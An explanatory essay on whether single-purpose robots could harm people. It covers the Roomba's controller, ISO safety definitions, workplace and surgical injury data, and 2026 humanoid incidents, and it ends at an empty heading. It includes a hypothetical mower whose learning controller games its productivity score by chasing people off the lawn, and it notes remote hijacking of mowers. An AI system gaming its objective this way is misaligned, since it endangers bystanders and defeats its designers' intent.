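# Whether robots built for one narrow purpose could be turned to harming people

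## What a narrow robot is, and four ways it can come to harm people

A narrow robot is designed, equipped and programmed for one task or a few related tasks. Household examples include robot vacuum cleaners and robot lawnmowers. People who build and study robots disagree about whether such machines could turn to harming people, and whether they are the right machines to worry about.

The roboticists Joe Jones and Rodney Brooks have both defended a version of the single-purpose argument. According to this argument, a robot built for one job contains only what that job needs, because every extra part or line of code adds cost, so it has neither the means nor the aims to harm people.

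According to the built-to-harm argument, the more likely danger to operators (the people who deploy, command or work beside a machine) comes from machines designed to harm people, since such a machine only has to select the wrong target. The main example is the autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone activates it. The Future of Life Institute's *10 reasons why autonomous weapons must be stopped*, a page from a campaigning non-profit, calls the behaviour of these weapons "dangerously unpredictable".

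### Sensors, controller and motors

*Robotics* (2021), the International Organization for Standardization's vocabulary standard, defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that travels, handles objects or positions them. Autonomy here means only that the machine can do its intended task based on its current state and what it senses, without a person stepping in. Sensors supply readings, such as whether a switch is open or closed. The controller, the hardware and software that govern the robot's behaviour, turns those readings into commands. Actuators, mostly electric motors in a household robot, turn the commands into motion.

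A controller can be very simple. In *Don't Fear the Robot*, Jones explains the one in Roomba, the floor cleaner that he and Paul Sandin proposed at the company iRobot in 1999 and that went on sale in 2002. The program needs at least two behaviours. Cruise ignores all the sensors and constantly signals the motors to drive forward. Escape monitors switches attached to the front bumper. If the left switch closes, the robot has hit something on its left, and Escape makes it spin right. If the right switch closes, it spins left, and if both close at once, the choice is arbitrary. If neither is closed, Escape sends no command. When both behaviours send commands, code called an arbiter lets only Escape's through, because Escape has the higher priority. The robot therefore drives until it bumps into something, turns until the way is clear and drives on. Given time, this random path covers the whole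 floor. The finished product needed a few more behaviours, which Jones built on the same principle.

Those two rules contain no term for dirt, floors or people. Later Roombas responded to more of their surroundings. Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, wrote in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) that the machine slows down near obstacles, detects stairs by three separate methods, and, when it detects the sound of dirt rattling in its suction system, circles the spot until the noise drops below a threshold. It still did not distinguish people from other obstacles.

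### Three things that "narrow" can describe

"Narrow" can describe a robot's body, its controller's skills or its controller's goal. A narrow body can act on the world in only a few ways. A Roomba, for example, can roll, turn and sweep, but no program will make it open a drawer. The controller's skills are what it can recognise and what it can make the body do. Its goal is the result it steers towards.

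A simple controller may not contain a goal. Cruise and Escape produce a clean floor, but that goal existed only in the minds of Jones and his colleagues. In a robot that plans, however, the controller stores a description of the desired result and searches for movements that would achieve it.

A robot's body, skills and goal can differ in how narrow they are. Baxter, a factory robot from Brooks's later company Rethink Robotics, had dexterous arms that could handle many kinds of work, but it only repeated the task a person had last trained it to do.

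The standard vocabulary has the same split. ISO defines an industrial robot as a "reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator", and the end of its arm has a mounting surface that takes a gripper, a welding gun or a spray gun. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), a draft revision of the standard, separates two layers of software in such a machine. The control program determines what the robot is capable of, and after installation only the manufacturer can modify it. The task program holds the instructions for one job, and the customer's programmer can write a new one. An arm that has welded the same seam for ten years is narrow because of its current tool and task program, and it stays narrow until someone changes them.

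A robot can also have broad skills in a narrow body. In 2014 Brooks considered connecting Watson, IBM's question-answering system, to a Roomba, and wrote that no one was really trying to do it. Engineers have since begun to run robots with vision-language-action models, general-purpose AI models that turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. These models don't require a versatile body. Broad skills can also serve a narrow goal. For example, a controller whose only goal was to keep grass short could in principle use route planning, speech and knowledge of people's habits to do so.

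Writers who call a machine narrow often don't say whether they mean its goals or its skills. The Robot Report quotes Brooks as saying that no AI system has "any intentionality" and that all of them are "very narrow tools" for solving some sub-problem. The first claim is about goals and the second is about skills, and a machine could fit either description without fitting the other.

### Intended use and foreseeable misuse

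Engineers who assess machine safety have their own way of separating a machine's purpose from its other uses. Their general standard is ISO 12100, *Safety of machinery* (2010). It defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, and a hazard as a potential source of harm, such as a moving blade. It does not cover damage to property, domestic animals or the environment. By this definition, a mower that damages a flowerbed or films the neighbours with its camera does no harm.

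Intended use is use in accordance with "the information for use provided in the instructions", so the manufacturer sets its limits by what it writes in the manual. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that the designer did not intend but that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour". KAN's *Reasonably foreseeable misuse*, a note from a German body for occupational safety and standardisation, explains that a manufacturer's risk analysis starts from the intended use, but that European machinery law also requires it to cover faults and how people can be expected to use the product in practice.

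ISO is revising the standard and opened a twelve-week ballot on the latest draft on 20 July 2026. The preview in Certifico's *ISO/DIS 12100.3* (2026) keeps the definition of foreseeable misuse word for word and hardly alters that of intended use. An earlier draft, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), gives examples of the behaviour that designers should expect. Operators may lose concentration, take the "path of least resistance", or feel pressure to keep the machine running whatever happens. Children may get to the machine, and untrained people may disable a safety function by accident.

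It is unclear whether a deliberate attack with a machine counts as foreseeable misuse. The definition seems wide enough to include one, since anyone can predict that somebody will try. But the people in these examples seem to misuse machines out of haste or inexperience, and none of them wants to hurt anyone.

### One lawnmower, four routes to harm

A hypothetical example can show how a narrow robot might injure someone. Suppose a company sells a 15-kilogram robot lawnmower. Two motors drive its wheels, and a third spins a disc of blades under the body. It has a satellite receiver, a map of the lawn, a camera, a bumper switch, and a lift sensor that stops the blades when the body leaves the ground. The owner starts it from a phone app, which also has a manual steering mode. The instructions allow it to mow a private garden unattended in daylight.

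**An accident during intended use.** The owner starts the mower as the instructions describe. A guest has fallen asleep at the edge of the lawn with one foot under a green blanket. The camera software classifies the blanket as grass, the bumper passes above the foot, and the blades cut it. A broken switch could have led to the same injury. The ISO draft of 2025 lists both component failures and software errors among the reasons a machine may malfunction.

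The injury happened while the mower was doing its intended job, mowing a private garden in daylight. It was therefore an accident and not a case of repurposing, which means putting a robot to an end outside its intended use, whoever or whatever brings that about. Such an accident, however severe, is not evidence that narrow robots go beyond their intended use.

**Misuse by the owner.** Suppose the lift sensor keeps stopping the mower on bumpy ground, so the owner tapes it down. A child later tips the mower up to look underneath, and the blades are still turning. Taping down the sensor is foreseeable misuse, but it is not repurposing, because the owner still only wanted to cut the grass. It becomes repurposing when the owner uses the mower for something else, such as giving a child a ride or attacking a neighbour by steering it manually at his ankles. Both count because the term covers any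 new purpose, including a harmless one.

**Takeover by an outsider.** In a takeover, someone the owner never authorised seizes control of the robot. For example, a stranger gets into the mower over the internet, steers it through the open gate and runs it into a passer-by. This is repurposing, and it requires no change to the machine. The 2025 draft states that a cybersecurity breach "does not introduce new hazards", though it can set off hazardous events. In this example, the hazard is the blades, which the mower already had. TechRadar's *Attack of the AI lawnmowers?* reported that a security researcher had remotely seized a real 200-pound mower outside a house in New York state.

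**Self-initiated departure.** A robot may also leave its intended use because of its own learning or planning, with no person directing it. For the mower, this takes a more elaborate story. Suppose the maker replaces the fixed rules with software that learns by trial and error and scores each session by the area cut per hour. People on the lawn lower the score because the mower has to stop for them. On a few days it happens to approach them faster than usual before braking, they step off the grass, and the score goes up. Over a summer the software gradually shifts towards fast approaches, until somebody jumps aside, falls and breaks a wrist.

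A mower that chases people off a lawn has been repurposed, even though it is still meant to keep the grass short, because repurposing depends on use and no manual lists chasing people as a use of the product. This case differs from that of the sleeping guest in how the controller selected the mower's movements. The guest's presence had no influence on the mower's path, but the software kept the fast approaches because of their effect on people.

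The example requires a controller that keeps learning after the sale, sensors that respond to people, and a score that improves when people leave. It doesn't work if any of these is missing. A mower with fixed rules like Cruise and Escape could run for decades without developing this behavior, because experience doesn't change its program.

The 2025 draft does list something close to this route, "unintended self-evolving behaviour of applied artificial intelligence", as a cause of malfunction, alongside power disturbances, damaged floors and cybersecurity breaches. That grouping suits a designer, who has to guard against all of them, but it is too coarse for the dispute over narrow robots, where a power cut, an intruder taking control and a machine that has learned to herd people are very different kinds of evidence.

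### Harm to one person and harm on a catastrophic scale

The mower injures one person at a time, and machine-safety standards deal mostly with harm of that size. The ISO draft suggests grading severity as slight, serious or death, and the extent of harm as one person or "several persons due to a single hazardous event", with no higher grade for either. Catastrophic harm goes far beyond this scale. It means so many deaths that a whole society suffers, or a loss of human control over society that people cannot reverse.

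Much of the disagreement about narrow robots comes from switching between these scales without saying so. Jones concludes that working robots will not take over the world. Robohub published Brooks's essay as an answer to fears of AI that is deliberately evil towards humanity. Neither Jones nor Brooks claims that a robot cannot hurt anybody, so their conclusions could be right even though a robot can cut someone's foot. The built-to-harm argument has two scales too. A weapon that turns on its operators may kill a handful of soldiers, while the Future of Life Institute also warns of conflicts that escalate by accident because autonomous weapons act so fast.

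The number of people who could be harmed also depends on the route. An accident happens only when someone is in the way of a particular mower's blade, and a malicious owner with one mower can harm only people nearby. A stranger who finds a flaw shared by every mower of the same model could reach all of them in an evening. Learned behaviour could spread just as widely if the maker copied what one mower had learned to the others. Brooks described research of that kind, called "cloud robotics", in 2014.

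Past accidents are a poor guide to events like these, which may be rare and large. The 2025 draft tells designers not to presume a low risk because of a clean accident record. But the machine's body still limits the harm it can do. If one person controlled ten thousand of these mowers, each would still weigh 15 kilograms and depend on a battery, and many would be behind garden fences. They could injure a great many people and perhaps kill some. That would be a disaster, but well short of the kind of catastrophe that worries people who write about AI taking over the world.

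## The argument that single-purpose robots stay with their purpose

Brooks, Jones and the Edinburgh computer scientist Alan Bundy have all written against the fear that machines will turn on humanity, Brooks in 2014, Bundy in 2017 and Jones in 2020. None of them numbered his premises, but between them their texts contain four:

1. The robot's body can do its task and little else.
2. The controller holds only the code and computing power that the task needs.
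3. The robot has no goals of its own and no knowledge of people.
4. Buyers won't pay for anything superfluous, so robots that carry more than their task needs don't survive on the market.

The conclusion is that a narrow robot will not set out to harm anyone.

Jones defends the premises about the controller and the market, and his account of the Roomba's design supports the premise about the body. An ordinary vacuum cleaner draws about 1,400 watts, which would have drained a Roomba-sized robot's battery in about a minute, so he and Sandin used the rotating brush of a carpet sweeper. They made the robot round so that it could always spin in place to escape an obstacle.

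Brooks bases his argument mainly on robots' goals and knowledge. In his Robohub essay, he listed what a machine would need to be successfully malevolent: intent, a direct understanding of the world, hands or tools that could outdo people's, and an understanding of humans deep enough to outwit them. He wrote that dogs and even sheep treat people as a special category, but the Roomba does not. Baxter came a little closer, since it stopped and backed off when it collided with someone. However, it had no category that included both the person in its way and the person who had trained it. Brooks also called the Roomba perhaps the robot with the most "volition and intention" in the world, but he meant only that it came out on a schedule and found its own way around, while most other robots repeated fixed motions or relied on a human operator to steer them.

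Bundy wrote about AI systems in general, most of which have no body. His examples were programs such as Deep Blue, which could beat the world chess champion but not move the pieces on a physical board. He thinks intelligence has many dimensions, so great progress along one need not carry over to the others. He also expects people to keep building many specialised machines, for much the same reason that they build aeroplanes and helicopters instead of ever more exact artificial birds.

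To hurt somebody deliberately, a robot would need the physical means, a way to detect where the person is, and something in its program that favours harm. It could not do so if any of these were missing, so the argument still holds if one of its first three premises is false. The market premise extends the conclusion from the Roomba to robots that nobody has built yet.

### A Roomba runs into a foot

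Jones's two-behaviour program is small enough to check completely. Its only inputs are the two bumper switches, which gives four possible readings.

| Left switch | Right switch | Cruise sends | Escape sends | Command that reaches the motors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | open | forward | nothing | forward |
| closed | open | forward | spin right | spin right |
| open | closed | forward | spin left | spin left |
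| closed | closed | forward | a spin in an arbitrary direction | that spin |

Suppose the robot approaches someone standing in a kitchen. Both switches are open, so it drives forward as it would in an empty room. When the left side of the bumper hits the person's foot, Escape overrides Cruise, and the robot spins right until the switch opens again. Then it drives off in its new direction. It would do the same if it hit a chair leg.

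In the program as Jones describes it, each command depends only on the current state of the two switches. Nothing stores earlier collisions, so if the robot hits the same foot fifty times, the fiftieth collision leaves the controller in the same state as the first.

To pursue someone, a robot has to turn towards them when they move away, so its commands must vary with the person's position while the two are apart. But when nothing is touching the bumper, this program's only command is to drive forward. The person's position affects the command only during a collision, and then the robot turns away from the side of the impact, so no sequence of bumps can make the robot pursue someone.

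The robot may still hit the same foot again by chance, and probably will in a narrow hallway. An onlooker could easily mistake this for persistence. Jones says that people who tell him what a Roomba is thinking always imagine complicated plans.

The finished Roomba had more behaviours than the table covers, including circling a dirty spot. If a person ate a biscuit on the carpet, the Roomba might have circled his feet, but it would have been responding to the crumbs rather than to him.

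However, this kind of program needs very little change to produce real pursuit. In 1989 Jones built Rug Warrior, which he describes as the Roomba's earliest conceptual ancestor. According to *Programmer's Bookshelf*, a review of a book by Jones and Flynn, Rug Warrior could have a "follow-light" behaviour that took priority over random wandering. The contents of a later textbook by Jones, as listed by the bookseller TextbookRush, include behaviours named IR_follow and VL_follow (presumably for infrared and visible light) alongside Cruise and Escape.

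A robot with a behaviour like that would follow a person carrying a lamp through a dark room, turning when they turned. It would have no more information about people than a Roomba has. Brooks's requirements fit a machine that could outwit humanity, but a machine needs almost none of them to follow one person. The reason a Roomba doesn't pursue people is that nobody gave it the necessary sensor and rule, which is closer to Jones's reasoning than to Brooks's.

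### Whether the market removes what a robot doesn't need

Jones knows of no commercially successful robot with "superfluous extras", and he counts spare computation among them. He concludes that working robots "don't have time to take over the world". Taken literally, this is a weak point, because the processor of a robot that cleans for an hour a day is mostly idle for the other twenty-three. But an idle processor does nothing without a program, and Jones's more serious claim is that a company that spent money on unnecessary capabilities would lose its customers.

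His own products are good evidence for this. Around 2000, a system to determine the Roomba's position would have added more than $1,000 to the cost, so he and his colleagues designed the robot to clean without one. His later robot Tertill, which weeds gardens, cuts the tops off weeds and comes back every day. Pulling weeds up by the roots, as gardeners do, would have required a way to extract roots and a way to identify plants by sight, both of which would have made the robot more expensive and less reliable.

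The same essay contains a counterexample. A few months before the launch, iRobot showed a prototype to a focus group, whose members liked it until they learned that it was a carpet sweeper with no vacuum. They then halved the price they were willing to pay. The project manager decided that the Roomba must have a vacuum "even if it does nothing". None of the engineers wanted a useless part, so Jones worked out how to get some real cleaning from a three-watt vacuum with a very narrow inlet. Because competition removes only what customers won't pay for, a robot can keep features its task doesn't need when customers will pay for them.

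The premise also covers only robots that sell. Jones says that cost matters little in research laboratories. Robots can also stay in use after their maker fails. Jones lists Rethink Robotics, the maker of Baxter, among the companies that were no longer in business by 2020. Brooks (2026) reports in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that one of the company's Sawyer robots worked in an Oregon factory until late 2025 and had run for 35,236 hours when it shut down.

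### "Will not harm" and "cannot be used to harm"

If all four premises are true of a robot, it won't set out to harm anyone, but a person might still be able to use it to harm someone.

The premise about goals and knowledge applies to the machine itself, but a person who takes control of it supplies both. A stranger can steer a hijacked mower at a passer-by even if the mower has no software for recognizing people. A minimal controller is not much of an obstacle either, because people can send a robot new commands or replace its program. *Hacking Roomba* (Kurt, 2007), published about five years after the Roomba went on sale, is a whole book for owners on the subject. The robot's body is still a limit, because a Roomba has only its wheels and brushes, whoever controls it.

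Even a robot built strictly for its task may need to allow control from outside. Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, points out that food delivery robots always have a remote human operator who can take over when there is a problem. By Jones's standard, the link to that operator isn't superfluous, since the robot can't do its job reliably without it. Brooks's present company, Robust AI, makes warehouse robots that can't be operated remotely, although anyone in the building can grab one by its handlebar and send it elsewhere. In both cases the task was narrow, but the makers still had to decide who could command the robot.

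Gill Pratt, then a programme manager at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, also dismissed the idea of killer robots. According to The Robot Report's summary of his view, people should be more afraid of smartphones and those who can access them.

The gap is a problem mostly for readers who take the argument as reassurance about misuse or security. Jones was writing about robots taking over the world. Brooks (2017), in an essay on mistaken predictions about AI, set aside military killer robots as a "very separate" issue from machines that come to dislike people and decide to destroy them.

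### Bundy's exception

Bundy accepted that narrow machines endanger individual people. For example, a medical program may recommend the wrong treatment for a disease it was not built to handle, and he noted that a self-driving car had already crashed in a situation its designers had not anticipated. He blamed people's habit of assuming that a machine that is brilliant at one task must be competent at others.

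Brooks described the same habit in his 2017 essay. If a person tells us a photograph shows people playing Frisbee, we assume that person also knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether anyone can eat one. The image-labelling programs of the time could produce the caption but could not answer such questions.

Bundy thought that such machines were no threat to humanity as a whole, unless people were foolish enough to let a simple machine launch weapons of mass destruction on its own. He had in mind the Strategic Defense Initiative, which Ronald Reagan and the physicist Edward Teller put forward in 1983. Satellites would have detected a Soviet missile launch and X-ray lasers would have destroyed the missiles on their way up, all within seconds, too fast for a human to check. Bundy was among the computer scientists who argued that the most likely result was a false alarm that started the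 war the system was meant to prevent. A moonrise and a flock of geese had already triggered missile early-warning systems, but those alarms did no harm because people were there to stop any retaliation.

The machine in this example could satisfy the premises about the body, the controller and the lack of goals as well as a Roomba does. It would have one task and would never depart from it. The premise that a body can do only its task is reassuring for a robot that sweeps floors, but not for one that fires weapons.

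A single-purpose robot's ignorance of people would add to the danger, because a machine that can't bear people malice also can't notice when it is about to kill them by mistake. A Roomba treats a foot as a chair leg for the same reason. Bundy proposed giving AI systems a model of their own limits, so that they could recognise an unfamiliar situation and call for human help. But this goes beyond the bare task, so Jones's designer would leave it out unless the buyer paid for it.

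### Premises that can go out of date

The table of switches and commands will remain accurate for any robot that runs only Cruise and Escape. Much of the rest of the argument describes the technology and prices of 2014 to 2020. By 2020, Jones had already noted that better ways for a robot to find its position had become available. Brooks's remark that no one was really trying to give a Roomba or a Baxter a broad understanding of the world is also out of date, because engineers now run robots with general-purpose models. His Frisbee example is out of date as well, because a general-purpose model that accepts images can answer most of those questions.

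The market premise could come to support the opposite conclusion. Brooks developed his approach to simple robots when computing power was scarce. Fernholz's New York Times profile, *He's the Godfather of Modern Robotics*, places one of his early breakthroughs in the 1980s, when limited computing constrained robot builders. In the first Roomba, the simplest controller was also the cheapest.

Jones expected every successful robot to remain the "simplest, lowest-cost solution" to a problem, but the lowest-cost solution may not be the simplest. If a company can license a general-purpose model for less than it costs to write special software for folding laundry, competition will push it to use the model. The laundry robot would then have a great deal of knowledge about people that it didn't need for folding shirts.

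Brooks also gave a reason for calm that doesn't depend on machines staying simple. In 2017 he argued that murderous superintelligences could not arrive by surprise, because people would first live with annoying machines, then grumpy ones, then belligerent ones, and would change both the machines and their surroundings along the way. This is plausible if machines become hostile slowly and visibly. It is less reassuring if a stranger takes over a machine, which may have given its owner no trouble before then.

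Even so, new technology won't change existing robots quickly. Brooks reported seeing factory computers that still ran Windows 3.0, released in 1990, because they did their job and nobody saw a reason to replace them. He says one of his companies has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. The premises may therefore fail for new products but still hold for many older machines.

### What Brooks and Jones have said since 2025

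Brooks has kept his main position. In 2018 he began a list of dated predictions, which he has reviewed every year. He marked "not in my lifetime", by which he means not before 2050, for a robot with any real idea of its own existence, or of the existence of humans "in the way that a six year old understands humans". He left that entry unchanged in both January and mid-2026. He also predicted that a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog would come no earlier than 2048.

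These dates fit reasonably well with his 2014 essay, where he wrote that thirty years might, with spectacular luck, produce AI with the intentionality of a lizard. But his standard is much higher than harm requires. A robot could recognise people with a camera and follow them around the house without understanding them the way a six-year-old does.

In the January scorecard, Brooks admitted that he had expected some big new thing in AI from 2023 onwards but had "no idea" that it would be large language models. He now thinks that these models need a lot of machinery around them to keep them "boxed in", because without it they produce plausible falsehoods and their uses can be annoying, stupid or dangerous. He counts vision-language-action models among the technologies in the current wave of hype. When a reader suggested that generative AI might shorten the decades that technologies usually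 take to spread, he called this the "this time is different" mistake in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*.

His warnings about robots have come to focus more on physical danger. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, an essay from September 2025, Brooks advised people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot because of the energy in its legs when it falls. He attributed no intent to the robot. He also predicted, much as Jones and Bundy had expected, that the humanoid designs of the day would give way to many different robots for specialised jobs, though people would still call them humanoids.

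There is less evidence about Jones, and none of it shows that he has changed his mind. In the podcast interview *The Untold Roomba Story*, Perrone promises listeners "No humanoid fantasies" from Jones. This fits Jones's 2020 essay but doesn't address whether a robot could turn to harm. His book about the Roomba's development, *Dancing with Roomba* (2026), is more likely to contain a fuller statement of his current view, since it has an appendix called "AI and Robots".

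## What the bodies of narrow robots can do to people

The first premise of the single-purpose argument is that a robot's body can do its task and little else. Even where this is true, it limits harm only if the task needs little energy and no dangerous tool. A factory robot that only lifts car doors still needs a body strong enough to kill someone.

A robot's physical properties limit the harm it can do. Its mass and speed determine how hard it hits, and the force of its motors determines how hard it can keep pressing afterwards. Its reach and mobility determine who is in danger. An arm bolted to the floor can't hit anyone beyond its reach, while a robot lawnmower can cross a garden. Tools and payload matter too, because an arm that is harmless with a sponge may be dangerous with a knife or a pan of hot oil.

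### The energy of four moving machines

Kinetic energy, the energy a body has because it is moving, is half its mass times the square of its speed:

E = ½mv²

A moving robot's kinetic energy in joules is half its mass in kilograms times the square of its speed in metres per second. A 3.5-kilogram robot vacuum driving at 0.3 metres per second has about 0.16 joules.

| Machine | Moving mass | Speed | Kinetic energy | Roughly the same as |
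|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum | 3.5 kg | 0.3 m/s | 0.16 J | an apple dropped 10 cm |
| Humanoid robot | 35 kg | 2 m/s | 70 J | a 7 kg bowling ball dropped 1 m |
| Industrial arm with its load | 100 kg | 2 m/s | 200 J | a 20 kg sack dropped 1 m |
| Car | 1,500 kg | 13.9 m/s (50 km/h) | 145,000 J | the same car dropped 10 m |

The humanoid's mass is that of the G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree, as reported in NDTV's *Dancing Robot Slaps Child In Face At Public Show In China* (2026). The other masses and all the speeds are round numbers chosen for illustration. The value for the arm is also simplified, since the parts near its base move more slowly than the tip.

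Kinetic energy increases with the square of speed, so even a light machine can be dangerous if it moves fast. At the humanoid's speed of 2 metres per second, the vacuum would have 7 joules of kinetic energy, about 44 times its normal amount.

A machine passes only part of its energy to the person it hits, and a car keeps most of its energy because it is so much heavier than a pedestrian. But bringing a 70-kilogram pedestrian up to the car's speed takes about 6,800 joules, nearly a hundred times the humanoid's total energy.

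A robot's kinetic energy depends on its mass and speed, not on how many jobs it can do. A self-driving car and a robot vacuum each have one job, yet the car has about 900,000 times as much energy. The humanoid can make the widest range of movements of the four, but it has less energy than an arm that only repeats one weld. Versatility matters mainly because it lets a machine reach more people, for instance by climbing stairs or opening doors.

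### Blades, crushing and fire

The formula is a poor guide to some injuries. The 15-kilogram lawnmower from the earlier example has about 2 joules of kinetic energy when it drives at half a metre per second, and so does a 5-gram blade under it moving at 30 metres per second. The blade can still cut a foot badly because its edge concentrates the force on a thin line, and the motor replaces the energy that each cut uses up.

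According to *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration*, researchers at the German Aerospace Center fitted a lightweight KUKA robot arm with sharp tools, such as a knife and a screwdriver, and drove them into lamb tissue and artificial skin. With collision detection switched off, the tools penetrated deep into the soft tissue.

A robot can crush someone without moving fast. If it pushes a person in an open room, it may only knock them aside, but if there is a wall behind them, its motors can keep adding force after the first contact. Claims Journal (2019) describes two such deaths in the United States. In 1984 a hydraulic robot pinned a die-cast operator in Michigan against a safety pole. In 2001 a worker put his head beneath a robot to look into a moulding machine, which then started to move and trapped his head against the robot's frame.

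A robot vacuum could do harm out of proportion to its 0.16 joules of kinetic energy mainly by catching fire. A 14.4-volt battery with a capacity of 3 ampere-hours, a plausible size for such a machine, stores about 155,000 joules, slightly more than the kinetic energy of the car in the table. The motors normally use this energy slowly, but if the battery short-circuits and catches fire, much of the energy can turn into heat within minutes.

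A small robot can also hurt someone by being in the way. If a person trips over a robot vacuum at the top of the stairs, nearly all the energy of the fall comes from their own body.

### Deaths and injuries at work

The best American data on deaths come from *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023). Layne, of the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, searched a federal census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", then read the description of each case to confirm that a robot was involved. He found 41 deaths in 26 years. In 34 of them the robot was stationary, and in 32 it struck or otherwise touched the worker while moving under its own power. Machinery caught or compressed the worker in 25 cases.

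At least 24 of the 41 died during maintenance. Where the type of maintenance was recorded, the worker had usually been clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Some of the other 17 may also have died during maintenance, because many of the older descriptions were too short to tell. Layne treats his maintenance figure as a lower bound and thinks his keyword search missed some deaths altogether.

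NIOSH had earlier counted more deaths over a shorter period, 61 between 1992 and 2015, according to Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*. The researchers presumably counted different machines as robots, a term that Layne notes has no unambiguous definition.

He did not record whether anyone had used a robot outside its intended purpose, so his totals could include such cases. But the individual cases he describes look like accidents. In two of them, a machine killed someone while making its usual movements. In the first American robot death, in 1979, an arm built to retrieve parts struck a car-plant worker and kept working, and nobody found the body for 30 minutes. In a later case, a worker was removing debris from a driverless forklift when it started up again and crushed him.

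*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) examined 369 accidents that injured operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019. Of these, 46% happened during operation, 43% during maintenance and 11% during installation or preparation. The accidents during operation typically happened when something was out of the ordinary, such as when a worker removed a foreign object without properly stopping the robot. Being caught or crushed was the most common type of accident, at 52%.

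Lee and his colleagues identified unsafe behaviour, which included going into dangerous places, as the direct cause of 237 accidents. That label can make an accident sound like the worker's fault alone, even when a gate that stopped the robot might have prevented it.

Less serious injuries are far more common. For *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (2026), Suresh, Konda and colleagues reviewed 2,399 possible cases and confirmed 1,076 as robot-related. About 85% of these claims involved only medical care or no more than a week off work, and one led to death benefits. The robot was unpowered in at least 202 of them. For example, some workers strained their backs lifting robot parts, injuries unrelated to the robot's programming.

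The annual number of claims fell by 51% over the twenty years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards may have helped. This is plausible, but they counted total claims rather than claims per robot and had no comparison group, so the data can't separate the standards' effect from other changes in Ohio's factories.

A robot's body also affects which parts of a person it injures. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders and colleagues, 2024) covers 77 severe accidents reported to the US workplace safety regulator from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them and mostly amputated fingers or fractured heads and torsos. Mobile robots caused the other 23 and mostly broke legs and feet.

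All these figures are about people at work, and most come from factories, so we can learn little from them about how often robot vacuums and lawnmowers injure people at home.

### Surgical robots

A surgical robot can be dangerous with very little kinetic energy because its instruments are already inside the patient. For *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) used language-processing software to extract 10,624 reports from a US Food and Drug Administration database, covering 2000 to 2013. The reports included 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries, in a period when American surgeons performed more than 1.7 million robotic procedures.

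The most relevant reports are the 1,078 that describe unintended operation of instruments, which involved 52 injuries and two deaths. Some of these instruments moved without the surgeon's command, but others wouldn't work or weren't recognised by the system. Electrical arcing and damaged instrument covers were involved in more injuries, nearly 193, including burns.

Most of the reported deaths don't seem to have been caused by the robot. Alemzadeh and colleagues reviewed the 86 deaths reported up to 2012. The people who filed the reports had attributed half of these deaths to the inherent risks of surgery, and nearly a third of the reports gave no usable cause. Manufacturers and distributors submitted about 98% of all reports in the database, and under-reporting is a known problem.

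In a newer series on robot-assisted hip replacement, *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) found 546 events in reports from 2017 to 2021. Hardware failures during the operation made up 56% of them. Neither analysis had a category for repurposing. An instrument that jerks or breaks during an operation is malfunctioning during its intended use, as is a mower with a broken bumper switch.

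### Humanoids that have hit people

Several videos from 2026 show humanoid robots hitting people. On 21 March, a robot that was probably a Unitree G1 struck a boy in the face during a dance show in Shaanxi province, China. According to NDTV, the robot was spinning with its arms outstretched inside a cordoned-off area, and it kept performing its programmed routine after handlers pulled it away.

Zakon.kz's *Ребенку досталась пощечина от робота на шоу в Китае* (2026) notes that the G1 has cameras and sensors and suggests that the system failed, but adds that the cause is unknown. There may also have been no failure. If the routine was a fixed sequence of movements that didn't respond to the cameras, the robot would have swung its arm whether or not a child was there.

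A second child was hurt at an amusement park in Xinjiang. Lim (2026) reports in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* that a kindergarten boy leaned in close to a robot performing a martial-arts routine, and its spinning kick hit him in the abdomen. According to Mandiner's *Botrány a robotbemutatón* (2026), local media said he was not seriously injured.

Lim puts the force of a G1's kick at about 100 newtons and compares it to the impact of a 10-kilogram object. But 100 newtons is just the weight of such an object at rest. A kick's force depends on how quickly the body stops the foot. If 3 kilograms of leg moving at 4 metres per second came to rest over 5 centimetres, the average force would be 480 newtons. These inputs are guesses, but they suggest the published figure could be much too low.

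In September, a humanoid robot in China kicked its developer and knocked the remote control out of his hand. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026), citing Reuters, says he dodged a second kick and was unhurt, and the robot ended in something like a bow or a martial-arts pose. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) says the robot was supposed to mimic human movements and seemed to malfunction, but gives no source for this. The final pose might mean that the kicks were part of a stored routine and the developer was standing too close.

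The video that looks most like retaliation comes from an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, where a robot called Syoma worked as an attraction and sales adviser. After a customer pushed it, the robot moved towards him, kicking and swinging its arms, until staff restrained it. Kiến Thức, a Vietnamese outlet, found no official explanation and no reported injuries. The outlet suggests that the robot may have been stepping and swinging its arms to regain its balance, and that a faulty sensor reading could have sent it in the wrong direction. Adevărul mentions other possibilities, including a programmed response to touch and a person controlling the robot remotely.

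The incident would be an accident if the robot was trying and failing to balance, but a case of repurposing if a remote operator made it kick a customer. The video alone can't show which happened, although the robot's control logs might. Infobae, in a round-up of similar videos, blames technical faults or programming errors, but no one has shown that either caused the Saratov incident. There is also no evidence that Syoma developed a new aim.

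Some humanoids are much stronger than the G1. Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) describes a company video in which the H2-X kicks in a car door and lifts the front of a vehicle. Unitree intends the robot for security and emergency rescue. At a demonstration in October, it failed a side flip and lost part of a leg.

### Limits that hold when the software is wrong

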